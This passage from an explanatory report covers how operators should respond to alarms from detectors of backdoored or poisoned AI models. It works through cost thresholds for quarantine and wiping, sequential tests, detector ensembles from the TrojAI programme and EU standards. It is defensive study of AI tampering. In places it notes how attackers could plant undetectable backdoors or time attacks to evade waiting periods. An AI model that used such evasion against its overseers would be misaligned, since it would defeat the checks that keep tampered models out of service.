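Their simplest illustration is a program *P* that should add and subtract numbers modulo *n* (going back to zero after *n* − 1) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and asks for

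(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The *u* cancels out, so the correct answer is unchanged. *P* never has to add *x* and *y* directly, so an error on that particular sum no longer matters. The calculation calls *P* three times, and if errors are independent, all three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or 61%. Since this is more than half, the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, which take 303 calls to *P*, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1%.

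The same idea protects a model that is accurate on average but has a backdoor on inputs of the attacker's choosing. The defender queries the model on random, ordinary-looking inputs and combines the results into an answer for the input in question. This works only if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender can check everything they assume about the suspect model. But nobody knows a comparable rule for combining answers to random questions into a good reply to a request for computer code, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

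The approach is most valuable where detection cannot work. Goldwasser and colleagues build on a 2022 result that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find unless it breaks standard cryptography. Any practical detector would raise alarms on such models about as often as on clean ones. The ratio *d* / *f* in Bayes' rule would then be about 1, so an alarm would barely change the probability of tampering. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because it would raise both rates together.

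Error rates don't affect the choice of remedy when the operator can afford to treat every model and the treatment works on poisoned models without significantly harming clean ones. In the example with 100,000 models, however, treating all of them would cost about 92 times as much as treating only the 1,087 flagged ones. A loss of two percentage points in accuracy might be acceptable for a suspected model, but treating every model would extend that loss to the whole collection.

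No remedy described here has been shown to meet all three conditions for large language models. Even where a remedy does meet them, a detector would still be useful, because applying the remedy to every model would not reveal that a supplier was sending poisoned ones.

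## How certain must a detector be before each response is worth taking?

In the invented collection where 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, an alarm from a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate was 8% likely to be true. That probability is high enough to justify taking a model out of service for a few hours, but not deleting it. Each response has its own action threshold, the probability of tampering above which it does more good than harm on average. This threshold depends on how much harm the response does if the alarm is false and how much it prevents if the alarm is true.

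### The action threshold

Let *K* be the cost of applying a response to a clean model, such as lost work and staff time. Let *L* be the loss that the response prevents on a tampered model, minus whatever the response itself costs there. If the probability of tampering is *p*, the response gains *p* × *L* on average and costs (1 − *p*) × *K*. It is worth taking when the gain is larger, which means when

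*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

Only the ratio of *K* to *L* matters, so an operator can measure both in any shared unit, such as money or hours. Suppose that quarantining a clean model causes a loss of 1 unit and quarantining a tampered one prevents a loss of 100. The threshold for quarantine is then 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose also that wiping a clean model causes a loss 1,000 units greater than quarantining it would, and that wiping a tampered one prevents a further loss of 100, perhaps because an intruder could have restarted the quarantined copy. The threshold for wiping is then 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. These losses are invented, and the rest of this section uses them. An alarm that is 8% likely to be true justifies quarantining the model but not wiping it.

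Medicine has the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *K* gives the formula above. The paper also reports that few doctors use the model, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

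One explanation they offer is double counting. When a doctor treats a patient to prevent another blood clot, the new clot is both the disease whose probability the doctor estimates and the harm the treatment should prevent, so the doctor may count it twice. Operators can make a similar mistake, because a backdoor does no harm until somebody uses the trigger. Suppose attackers use only one backdoor in ten, and each use causes a loss of 1,000. The average loss per tampered model is then 100, which already accounts for the nine unused backdoors. An operator who also divides the 8% probability by ten will compare 0.8% with the 1% threshold and wrongly leave the model running.

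Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the decision-maker give harm from the treatment more weight than harm from the disease. An operator who considers damage from its own software twice as bad as equal damage from an attacker can double *K*, which raises the threshold for quarantine from 1% to 2% and for wiping from 91% to 95%.

### The highest tolerable false-positive rate

The probability that an alarm is true follows from Bayes' rule, so the action threshold also sets a limit on the false-positive rate *f*. Per scan, a detector produces *b* × *d* true alarms, each of which saves *L*, and (1 − *b*) × *f* false alarms, each of which costs *K*. The response does more good than harm if

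*f* < (*b* × *d* × *L*) / ((1 − *b*) × *K*)

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a detection rate of 88%, quarantine is worth taking if the false-positive rate is no more than 8.8%. Wiping is worth it only if the rate is no more than 0.0088%, or about 1 clean model in 11,000. The table shows how these limits change with the base rate.

| Base rate | Highest tolerable rate for quarantine | Highest tolerable rate for wiping instead of quarantine |
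|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Any rate | 0.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 0.089% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8% | 0.0088% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.88% | 0.00088% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.088% | 0.000088% |

When 1 model in 10 is tampered with, the probability of tampering exceeds the 1% threshold before any scan, so quarantine is worthwhile without an alarm. It may be worthwhile even after the model passes a scan. In the earlier example of a known intrusion, a pass lowered the probability from 10% to 1.3%, which is still above the threshold for keeping the model out of service.

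At these limits, a response does as much harm as good, so a sensible target is well below them. With a false-positive rate of 8.8%, a scan of 100,000 models would quarantine 8,800 clean ones to catch 88 poisoned ones, and the harm would cancel the benefit. At 1%, the benefit would still be 8,800 units, but the harm would fall to 999.

The two limits also require very different amounts of testing. To show at 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 8.8%, a tester has to run the detector on 33 clean models without a false alarm. Showing that the rate is below 0.0088% takes about 34,000 clean models, again without a false alarm.

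The formula sets no separate limit on the false-negative rate. A detector that caught only 5% of poisoned models would still justify quarantining the models it flags if its false-positive rate were below 0.5%. The poisoned models it misses pose no more risk than they would without it, unless the operator treats a pass as proof that a model is clean and relaxes other precautions.

The base rate must be the chance of tampering in the period each scan covers. If 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with per year, the chance on any one day is about 1 in 365,000. For a daily scan whose errors are independent from day to day, the tolerable false-positive rate for quarantine is about 0.024% per scan, rather than the 8.8% that the annual base rate would give.

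The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which stops being true when there are many. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that averaged 99.4% accuracy in tests. On live data from many computers, it raised far more false alarms than expected because malicious commands were so rare. Stamp warns that so many false alarms hide the true ones, and advises against sending analysts an alert for every detection without further filtering. Sending an alert can therefore have a high *K* when analysts have already received a thousand that day, even though a single false alert does almost no harm.

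### Why wiping must be compared with quarantine

The example compared wiping with quarantine because an operator who can wipe a model can usually quarantine it instead. Comparing wiping with doing nothing would overstate the benefit of wiping by counting harm that quarantine would also have prevented.

Comparing wiping only with doing nothing causes the largest error when the possible harm is large. Suppose a tampered model would cause a loss of 100,000 if it stayed in service. Quarantine would prevent 99,900 of that loss and wiping would prevent all of it. On a clean model, quarantine still causes a loss of 1 and wiping a loss of 1,001. The threshold for wiping rather than doing nothing is then 1%, so an alarm that is 8% likely to be true seems to justify wiping. But the average net gain at 8% is about 7,100 from wiping and about 8,000 from quarantine. As before, wiping prevents only 100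 more than quarantine does, so the threshold for wiping rather than quarantining is still 91%.

Destroying a system is therefore justified only if a severe threat would continue after quarantine. To judge this, the operator should ask what the model could still do once it is out of service, which depends mainly on who else can reach its files.

The same reasoning applies to milder responses, and having one available makes stronger responses harder to justify. If withdrawing the model's permission to start programs causes 0.2 units of loss on a clean model and prevents 80 of the 100 units of loss on a tampered one, the threshold for doing so is about 0.25%. Quarantine then adds 0.8 units of loss on a clean model and prevents only 20 more on a tampered one, so its threshold rises from 1% to 3.8% and its tolerable false-positive rate falls from 8.8% to 2.2%.

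### Keeping the choice open

Quarantine also leaves the operator free to wipe the model later, which matters if new evidence could change the decision.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies the threshold model to a doctor who can give a treatment, withhold it, or order a test first. The model then has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and between them tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

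An operator with a quarantined model is in a similar position. Say that an investigation would confirm tampering in 90% of tampered models, wrongly condemn 1% of clean ones, and cost 5 units (again invented figures). The average gains, compared with leaving the model in quarantine, are:

- **Wipe at once:** 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)
- **Investigate, then wipe only if tampering is confirmed:** 90*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 5

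Investigating is worthwhile when *p* is above 15%, and it is better than wiping immediately until *p* reaches 98.5%. Without the option to investigate, the threshold for wiping would be 91%. When *p* is 95%, wiping immediately gains 45 units on average, while investigating first gains 80 because it spares nearly all the clean models.

This calculation assumes that a tampered model does no further harm while the operator investigates. If waiting removed half the benefit of wiping, the threshold for an immediate wipe would be 94%, still higher than 91%. The advantage of waiting disappears only if the delay removes nearly all of that benefit.

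More evidence is useful only if it can change what the operator does. A US National Academies text describes an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. Many doctors would consider this difference too small to justify the test. If these were probabilities of tampering, the test would not help the operator decide whether to quarantine, because both are far above the 1% threshold. It could determine whether to wipe, because the 91% threshold lies between them.

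In the running example, the probability after the alarm is 8%. A positive result from the investigation would raise it to 89%, just short of the threshold for wiping. The investigation therefore could not justify a wipe, but it might still be worthwhile as a way to return clean models to service.

### Fixed ceilings in safety engineering

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for factories and trains face a similar problem but often solve it differently, by setting a limit on how often the system may fail and checking that the design stays below it. Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, give the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

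| Level | Failures per demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an event that requires a response, such as dangerously high pressure in a pipe. Demands count as rare if they occur at most once a year and at most twice as often as engineers test the system for hidden faults. For a tampering detector, a demand would be a tampered model, and the closest equivalent to failure on demand would be the false-negative rate. But failure on demand covers the whole chain from sensor to valve, so it would also include cases where the detector raised an alarm but the quarantine command failed.

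By this measure, the Microsoft scanner's miss rate of 12% on fixed-output backdoors is slightly too high even for SIL 1. The LoRAScan filter missed 1.5% of triggered prompts, which would put it in SIL 1, and UNMASK missed 0.7%, which would put it in SIL 2.

These comparisons make the detectors look better than they are, because a sensor on a pipe doesn't face an attacker trying to evade it. IEC (2026), which publishes the standard, states this limit in the scope of the third edition. Beyond the analysis of hazards and risks, the series sets no requirements for malicious acts and refers readers to separate security standards. The current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association expects the new one in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

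The ceilings partly depend on an estimate of how often danger arises. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that when a safety function is rarely needed, engineers divide the tolerable rate of hazardous events by the rate of demands to get the permitted failure rate. If an operator expects tampering once in five years and tolerates an undetected case once in fifty years, the detector may miss at most 10% of cases.

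### The separate limit on needless shutdowns

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits only failures to act. IEC 61508 classes a needless shutdown as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that such a shutdown can still do harm. It interrupts production, stresses components, and may lead to accidents when staff restart the plant. An airbag that inflates during normal driving can cause the kind of accident it was meant to protect against.

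A needless wipe is more like that airbag than like an ordinary shutdown. Even a needless quarantine may be dangerous if people rely on the model, for instance to monitor a network for intruders.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, requires designers to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety function, according to *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020). Ye, a safety consultant, says engineers often ignore this requirement because they concentrate on failures to act. Ignoring it can make the plant less safe, because operators who lose trust in a system that keeps stopping production may bypass it.

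The limit is a frequency, so the false-positive rate it allows depends on how much an operator scans. Suppose a company makes 2,000 scans of clean models a month, with independent errors. If it accepts one needless quarantine a month, its false-positive rate for quarantining may be at most 0.05%. If it accepts one needless wipe in ten years, the rate for wiping may be at most about 0.0004%. The company can set both limits without estimating the base rate or the harm from an attack.

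Measures that reduce one kind of failure may increase the other. Ye describes a pipeline with two safety valves. If one sticks open, the other can still stop the flow, but either can also close by mistake, so needless stops are twice as common as with one valve. Requiring two of three sensors to agree guards against both kinds of failure, but only if the sensors rarely fail for the same reason. In Ye's simplified formula, the rate of needless stops under this arrangement is roughly the rate for one sensor multiplied by the fraction of its failures that have a cause in common with the others. Detectors that react to the same harmless quirk of a model would share many false alarms, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of tampering than agreement between independent detectors.

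### Numbers in AI law and standards

The EU's AI Act requires the systems it classifies as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article sets no maximum false-positive or false-negative rate and does not specify which response should follow which kind of alarm.

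Providers must declare a system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions for use. But accuracy is a poor measure of a tampering detector, because even a useless one can score highly when tampering is rare. The article tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could eventually produce more useful figures. The law firm Lewis Silkin commented that the Act does little to indicate what measures against such attacks would be "appropriate".

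The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a more detailed standard, *prEN 18282*, to support the security requirements of Article 15. The draft, which went out for comment in May 2026, has separate clauses on detecting and responding to data poisoning and model poisoning, and another on acceptance criteria for tests. According to its scope, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. The introduction describes the aim as proportionate mitigation and lets providers use alternatives when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their documentation. Acceptable error rates could therefore differ between systems.

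The standard is planned for publication in January 2027. If the EU then cites it in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so any numerical criterion in it would be important. Another European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, already sets baseline security requirements for AI, and Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning among the risks it addresses. An operator bound by either standard should check its clauses for numerical limits. Article 15 itself lets providers choose error rates based on their judgement of the circumstances and risks.

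### Testing both methods on the example

The main objection to the action threshold is that nobody knows the costs. Estimates of *L* are especially weak because a few terrible cases can dominate the average. In the example, *L* was 100 for quarantine. Suppose 1 tampered model in 1,000 would instead cause a loss of a million that quarantine would prevent. The average *L* becomes about 1,100, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.09%, and the tolerable false-positive rate rises from 8.8% to 97%. A guess about one model in a thousand has changed the threshold elevenfold, and no data on ordinary incidents could show whether the guess was right.

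The operator can partly avoid this problem by starting from the detector and working out how large the losses would have to be to justify each response. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the example produces about 11 false alarms for every true one, so quarantine is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 11 times *K*. An operator may be unable to say whether a working backdoor would do 100 or 10,000 times as much harm as a few hours without the model, but either figure justifies quarantine. Wiping is worthwhile only if the extra loss it prevents is more than about 11 times the extra loss it causes. In the example, the extra loss prevented is only a tenth of the extra loss caused, so wiping would still be a mistake even if that ratio were 100 times higher.

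Under a fixed ceiling on error rates, a harmful detector can pass and a useful one can fail. Suppose a detector must miss fewer than 10% of tampered models, as SIL 1 requires. A detector that misses 5% and wrongly flags 10% of clean models passes. But in the collection of 100,000 models, quarantining every model it flags would prevent 9,500 units of loss and cause 9,990, a net loss. The Microsoft scanner fails the same rule because it misses 12% of tampered models. Yet its false-positive rate is only 1%, so quarantining the models it flags would produce a net gain of about 7,800 units.

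Capping the false positive rate helps, but the right cap depends on what share of models are poisoned. A 1% cap is stricter than quarantine requires when 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned. When only 1 in 100,000 is, a detector at that cap causes about 11 times as much loss as it prevents.

A limit on an average can also allow bad individual decisions. The filter SAFER, by Hu and colleagues, accepts as many requests as it can while keeping the average share of triggered ones within a set limit. If 900 requests each had a 1% chance of containing a trigger and several hundred more each had a 50% chance, a filter with a 10% limit would accept about 200 of the second group, because the first group keeps the average low. An action threshold applies to each request separately, so it would block the entire second group if a miss did more harm than a needless refusal.

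The two methods can also disagree about the same test results. The Microsoft scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21%. An operator who requires proof that the rate is below 8.8% must therefore reject automatic quarantine. An operator who goes by average costs needs only the average of the plausible rates to be below 8.8%. If every rate was considered equally likely before the test, that average is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, so quarantine is narrowly worthwhile. The second operator's reasoning is acceptable when a mistake interrupts service for a few hours. It would be reckless for an irreversible response, since the operator could not correct the estimate after seeing the first false alarms.

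An outsider can check a fixed ceiling, and a manager who wants to keep a profitable model running can't get around it by lowering an estimate of *L*, as they could with the cost calculation. The operator can keep these advantages by using the cost calculation to choose the ceilings and then fixing them in writing before any alarm occurs. The calculation should use the lowest plausible base rate, because false alarms do the most damage when tampering is rare. If the base rate in the example could be as low as 1 in 10,000, the ceiling for quarantine would be 0.88%, which a tester could verify with about 340 clean models. The ceiling for wiping would be 0.00088%, which would take about 340,000 clean models to verify, far more than any scanner test described earlier used.

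## How can a response grow in steps as evidence builds up?

An alarm too weak to justify wiping a model can still justify a less disruptive step, which can give the operator time to run better tests. In the running example, withdrawing a model's permission to start programs was worthwhile once the probability of tampering passed about 0.25%. Quarantining it as well was worthwhile above 3.8%, and wiping it above 91%. An operator can therefore withdraw the permission at the first sign of tampering, run another test, and quarantine the model only if that test also points to tampering.

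A stepped response works only if the early step limits the harm, and withdrawing permissions does not stop a backdoor that works through text alone. The step may also warn the attacker, who could then use the backdoor in any way still available. A quick follow-up test reduces both problems and makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the model gets its permissions back sooner.

### How long to wait after an alarm

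*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (*INFORMS Journal on Computing*, 2008) studies a detector that watches the users of a computer system. Few of the users are hackers, so most of the detector's alarms are false. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait before acting on an alarm. It finds the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that weighs each decision by its effect on all later ones.

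The optimal policy is often hard to implement, so the study also derives a "myopic" policy, which accounts only for the near future. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common rules such as the m-strike rule, which acts after a fixed number of alarms.

A three-strikes rule treats a user flagged on three days in a row the same as one flagged on three days out of ten, though the second may be much less likely to be a hacker. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 user in 1,000 is a hacker, and each day the detector flags 80% of hackers and 5% of other users, independently of earlier days. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a user is a hacker by 16, so a user flagged on three days in a row is 80% likely to be one. Each day without an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. For the user flagged on three days out of ten, the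 seven days without alarms cut the probability to less than 1 in 13,000, which is lower than before the first alarm.

*The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) considers the detector's settings and the waiting time together. This makes sense because an operator who plans to wait for more evidence can use a more sensitive first alarm.

### Response as a stopping problem

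The same trade-off between acting too early and too late appears in Hammar's *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm. It treats intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem, in which the task is to choose the best moment to act while evidence is still coming in.

In the model, an intrusion may begin at any time, and the defender cannot see it directly. After each new batch of alerts, the defender updates the probability that an intrusion is under way and lets the system continue or uses one of a limited number of defensive actions. Acting too early disrupts the service, while acting too late gives the attacker more time.

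If the defender has only one action, the best strategy is to use it once the probability of an intrusion reaches a certain threshold. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), an earlier paper by Hammar and Rolf Stadler, works through a small example in which the defender earns 100 points for stopping an intrusion and loses 90 for each step it continues. The threshold in this example is 35.7%.

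*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021), the paper behind the thesis's first case study, proves that when a defender has several actions available, each has its own threshold. The thresholds rise as the defender uses up the actions. A defender with several actions left gives up little by using one, but the last is worth saving until an intrusion is very likely. The theorem doesn't specify which action should come first, though an operator would naturally start with the mildest.

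The proof for several actions assumes, roughly, that a higher reading is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. Detectors of poisoned models can violate this assumption. When Sun and colleagues ran the Microsoft scanner on models with task-level poisoning, the clean models had the higher median score, so responding more strongly to higher scores would have targeted the wrong models.

To test the approach, Hammar built a "digital twin", a working copy of a computer network with emulated users and attackers. Hammar used measurements from the twin in a simulation to learn the thresholds, then evaluated the learned strategies on the twin. In the thesis, Hammar claims the first demonstration of an optimal response to intrusions on an IT infrastructure, where "optimal" means optimal for the model used in the simulation. Testing on the twin is a stronger test than simulation alone, but the attackers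 did only what the researchers had programmed, and none of them poisoned AI models.

Adding steps to a response does not always improve it. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) analyses a system with three states and three possible controls. It finds that even when the detectors never err, responding during the intermediate stages of an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally. Which approach is better depends on how attacks develop and how well the responses work. For an operator whose main fear is swapped weights, reloading the model from a trusted copy every night might well work better than an elaborate sequence of alarms.

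### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to keep testing until the evidence is strong enough in either direction. His sequential test keeps track of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the model is tampered with than if it is clean. Testing stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits. For a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a false-negative rate of 5%, these are:

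- **Act** when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.05) / 0.0001 = 9,500.
- **Clear the model** when the ratio falls to 0.05 / (1 − 0.0001), or about 0.05.

The upper limit keeps false alarms rare because any series of results that reaches it is at least 9,500 times more probable for a tampered model than for a clean one. A tampered model reaches the limit at most 100% of the time, so a clean model reaches it at most 1 time in 9,500, or 0.0105%, which is slightly above the target.

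In an invented example, each test flags 60% of tampered models and 10% of clean ones, and the errors are independent. An alarm multiplies the ratio by 6, and a pass multiplies it by 0.44 (0.4/0.9). Six alarms in a row reach the upper limit, and four passes in a row reach the lower one. Clean models need about 6 tests on average and tampered ones about 13, while a fixed-length series would need 21 tests on every model to achieve the same error rates. Because most models are clean, the stepwise approach needs far fewer tests overall.

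Each test has to examine something new, since repeating a fixed scan adds no evidence. The ratio also depends on the stated detection rate. If an attacker chooses a backdoor that raises the alarm no more often than a clean model does, Wald's test will almost certainly clear the model, and quickly.

The test also assumes that the model's condition does not change during the series. If tampering happens after months of clean results, those results may already have pushed the ratio so low that new alarms have little effect. Methods for continuous monitoring avoid this by not letting the ratio fall below 1, so earlier clean results cannot offset later alarms.

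Wald's limits control the error rates but don't depend on how rare tampering is. If 1 model in 1,000 is tampered with, a ratio of 9,500 gives a 90.5% probability of tampering, just short of the threshold for wiping. If 1 model in 10,000 is tampered with, the same ratio gives only 49%. An operator can instead start with the probability threshold for each action and calculate the ratio needed to reach it.

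| Step | Probability needed | Ratio needed if tampering starts at 1 in 1,000 | Ratio needed if it starts at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to start programs | 0.25% | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Quarantine as well | 3.8% | 40 | 0.36 |
| Wipe instead of quarantining | 91% | 9,990 | 90 |

A ratio below 1 means the step is worthwhile before any test. In the 1-in-1,000 case, one alarm from the running example's scanner has a ratio of 88, which is enough for quarantine. Two independent alarms of that strength have a combined ratio of 7,744, which is still not enough for wiping.

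### Combining detectors

If two detectors each flag 1% of clean models and their errors are independent, both will flag a clean model 0.01% of the time. But if the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, both will flag a clean model 0.3% of the time, which is thirty times as often.

Requiring both detectors to agree also lets more tampered models through. Two-out-of-three voting avoids this because, if errors are independent, it catches more tampered models than any single detector does. Its false-positive rate is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The table assumes that each detector catches 88% of tampered models and that misses are independent. Its last column assumes that 30% of each detector's false alarms are common to all the detectors.

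| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate, independent errors | False-positive rate, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 88% | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 77% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Two of three | 96% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

In the hypothetical collection of 100,000 models, requiring both detectors to agree would give about 77 true alarms and 10 false ones if their errors were independent. With the overlap in their errors, there would be about 300 false alarms, and precision would fall from 89% to 20%.

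An operator can measure the overlap by running the second detector on clean models that the first has flagged. The second detector's false-positive rate on ordinary clean models cannot replace this measurement. Running the detectors in this order also saves computing time when the second is slow, because it has to examine only about 1% of the collection.

Evidence from the TrojAI programme, in which several research teams submitted detectors for the same sets of models, suggests that different detectors share false alarms. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and found that, over twelve rounds, at least half of the teams had judged the same 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%) to be poisoned. They suspected that some of these models had natural trojans. A vote among the detectors would have judged many of the 126 poisoned. However, the detectors had not been set for a very low false-positive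 rate, so an operator with stricter thresholds should not expect the same 7%.

### What the TrojAI ensembles achieved

The programme also tested more elaborate combinations of detectors, called ensembles. For nine rounds, the researchers fed the probabilities from the better detectors into two statistical methods that learned how much weight to give each detector. One was a regression that drops unhelpful detectors, and the other was a more complex method that used them all. The researchers measured performance by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the probabilities are closer to the truth and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

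An ensemble beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the models used to fit the weights, but in only five rounds on new models. The best result was in a round on film and product reviews, where the simpler ensemble had a loss of 0.152 and the best individual detector had a loss of 0.241. In a round on question answering, the ensembles had losses of 0.483 and 0.701, compared with 0.399 for the best individual detector.

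The ensembles' results were also less stable. Between the two sets of models, the loss of the best single detector changed by an average of 14%, compared with 51% and 60% for the ensembles. Reese and colleagues blame overfitting and similarity between the detectors, many of which were successive versions from one team. The average correlation between detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Those figures probably overstate the problem, since two accurate detectors will agree on most models even if their errors are unrelated.

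A further, more encouraging experiment combined as few detectors as possible using a random forest, a method that averages many small decision trees. In one round, five detectors from three teams had a loss of 0.149 on new models, practically the same as all 17 together. The best forest limited to a single team's detectors had a loss of 0.233. In another round, four detectors from two teams had a loss of 0.218, against 0.280 for the better team alone. Using detectors from different teams seems to matter more than using many detectors.

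None of these losses is a false-positive rate, and half the models in each random-forest round were poisoned. An operator who combines detectors still has to test the finished combination on fresh clean models.

### A randomised test of waiting

No trial appears to have compared fast and slow responses to tampering alarms, but cardiologists have compared them in implanted defibrillators. These devices monitor a patient's heartbeat and automatically treat dangerous rhythms with a shock or a burst of rapid pacing. They can also misclassify a harmless fast rhythm as dangerous. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that doctors used to believe devices had to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates to prevent sudden death, even though this caused more needless shocks.

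The MADIT-RIT trial tested that belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients, who had received a device as a precaution, to one of three ways of programming it. One group's devices had conventional settings, another's treated only heart rates above 200 beats a minute, and the third's waited longer before treating. *Mortality Reduction in Relation to Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Programming* (2014) describes the design.

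Both changes greatly reduced needless treatment. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a review of device settings, reports that needless treatment in the group with the higher heart-rate threshold occurred at about a fifth of the conventional rate (hazard ratio 0.21). The hazard ratio for death from any cause in that group was 0.45.

Justified treatments also became less common, without an increase in bad outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), says this suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms end by themselves. It adds that the pacing bursts may have done harm.

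The evidence on needless treatment is stronger than the evidence on deaths. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, also found fewer needless shocks when devices observed 30 of 40 heartbeats instead of 18 of 24, with no increase in fainting. In an earlier study, PREPARE, 9% of patients with less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of others, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*. But few patients in MADIT-RIT died, and the trial's researchers called for more work, according to *AHA: Patients Benefit with Changes in ICD Programming* in Cardiovascular Business. The American College of Cardiology calls the findings hypothesis-generating.

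The useful finding for tampering alarms is that a quick automatic response can do more harm than a slow one, even when the danger is real and deadly. The finding is little help in deciding how long to wait, because a fast heartbeat may settle within seconds, but a backdoor stays in the weights until somebody removes it. Unlike a heart, an attacker can also learn the device's settings and, knowing that the software waits ten minutes, try to finish in nine. Waiting is safer if the operator has already withdrawn the model's dangerous permissions.

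### A sequence for one flagged model

The following sequence applies to the coding assistant from the opening example. All its error rates and time limits are invented, and the starting probability of tampering is 1 in 1,000. The nightly scan has a deliberately low alarm threshold, so it flags 95% of tampered models and 10% of clean ones. A different kind of detector then examines the flagged models and flags 80% of the tampered ones and 5% of the clean ones. Finally, a test program runs suspected triggers on an isolated copy. It reports hidden behaviour in 90% of the tampered models that reach it and 1% of the clean ones.

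| Step | Trigger | Time limit | Exit condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to start programs; save weights and logs | The nightly scan raises an alarm (probability of tampering 0.9%) | 1 hour for the second detector | The second detector passes the model (0.2%) | Return the permission and rerun failed tasks |
| Quarantine the model; a spare model takes over | The second detector also raises an alarm (13%) | 24 hours for the trigger tests | The trigger tests find nothing (1.5%) | Return the model to service, but withhold the permission until new evidence brings the probability below 0.25% |
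| Restore an earlier version; keep the suspect weights offline | The trigger tests confirm hidden behaviour (93%) | 7 days to find the source | The behaviour has an innocent explanation, such as the developer's own fingerprint | Put the saved weights back |

If a test does not finish within its time limit, the model stays at its current step and the software calls an engineer. A crashed test is not evidence of tampering, but treating it as a pass would give an attacker a reason to crash it.

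Each extra test in the sequence protects clean models but may also miss tampered ones. In the collection of 100,000 models, the sequence would restrict 9,990 clean models for up to an hour, quarantine about 500 of them for up to a day, and replace 5. It would also replace 68 of the 100 tampered models. Of the other 32, the nightly scan would miss 5, 19 would return to service with full permissions after the second detector cleared them, and 8 would return without permission to start programs.

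The final probability of 93% is above the 91% threshold for wiping, but not by a safe margin. If the trigger tests wrongly confirmed 2% of clean models instead of 1%, the probability would be 87%. The automatic sequence therefore stops at restoring an earlier version, which the operator can still reverse.

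## Does asking a person to confirm reduce the errors?

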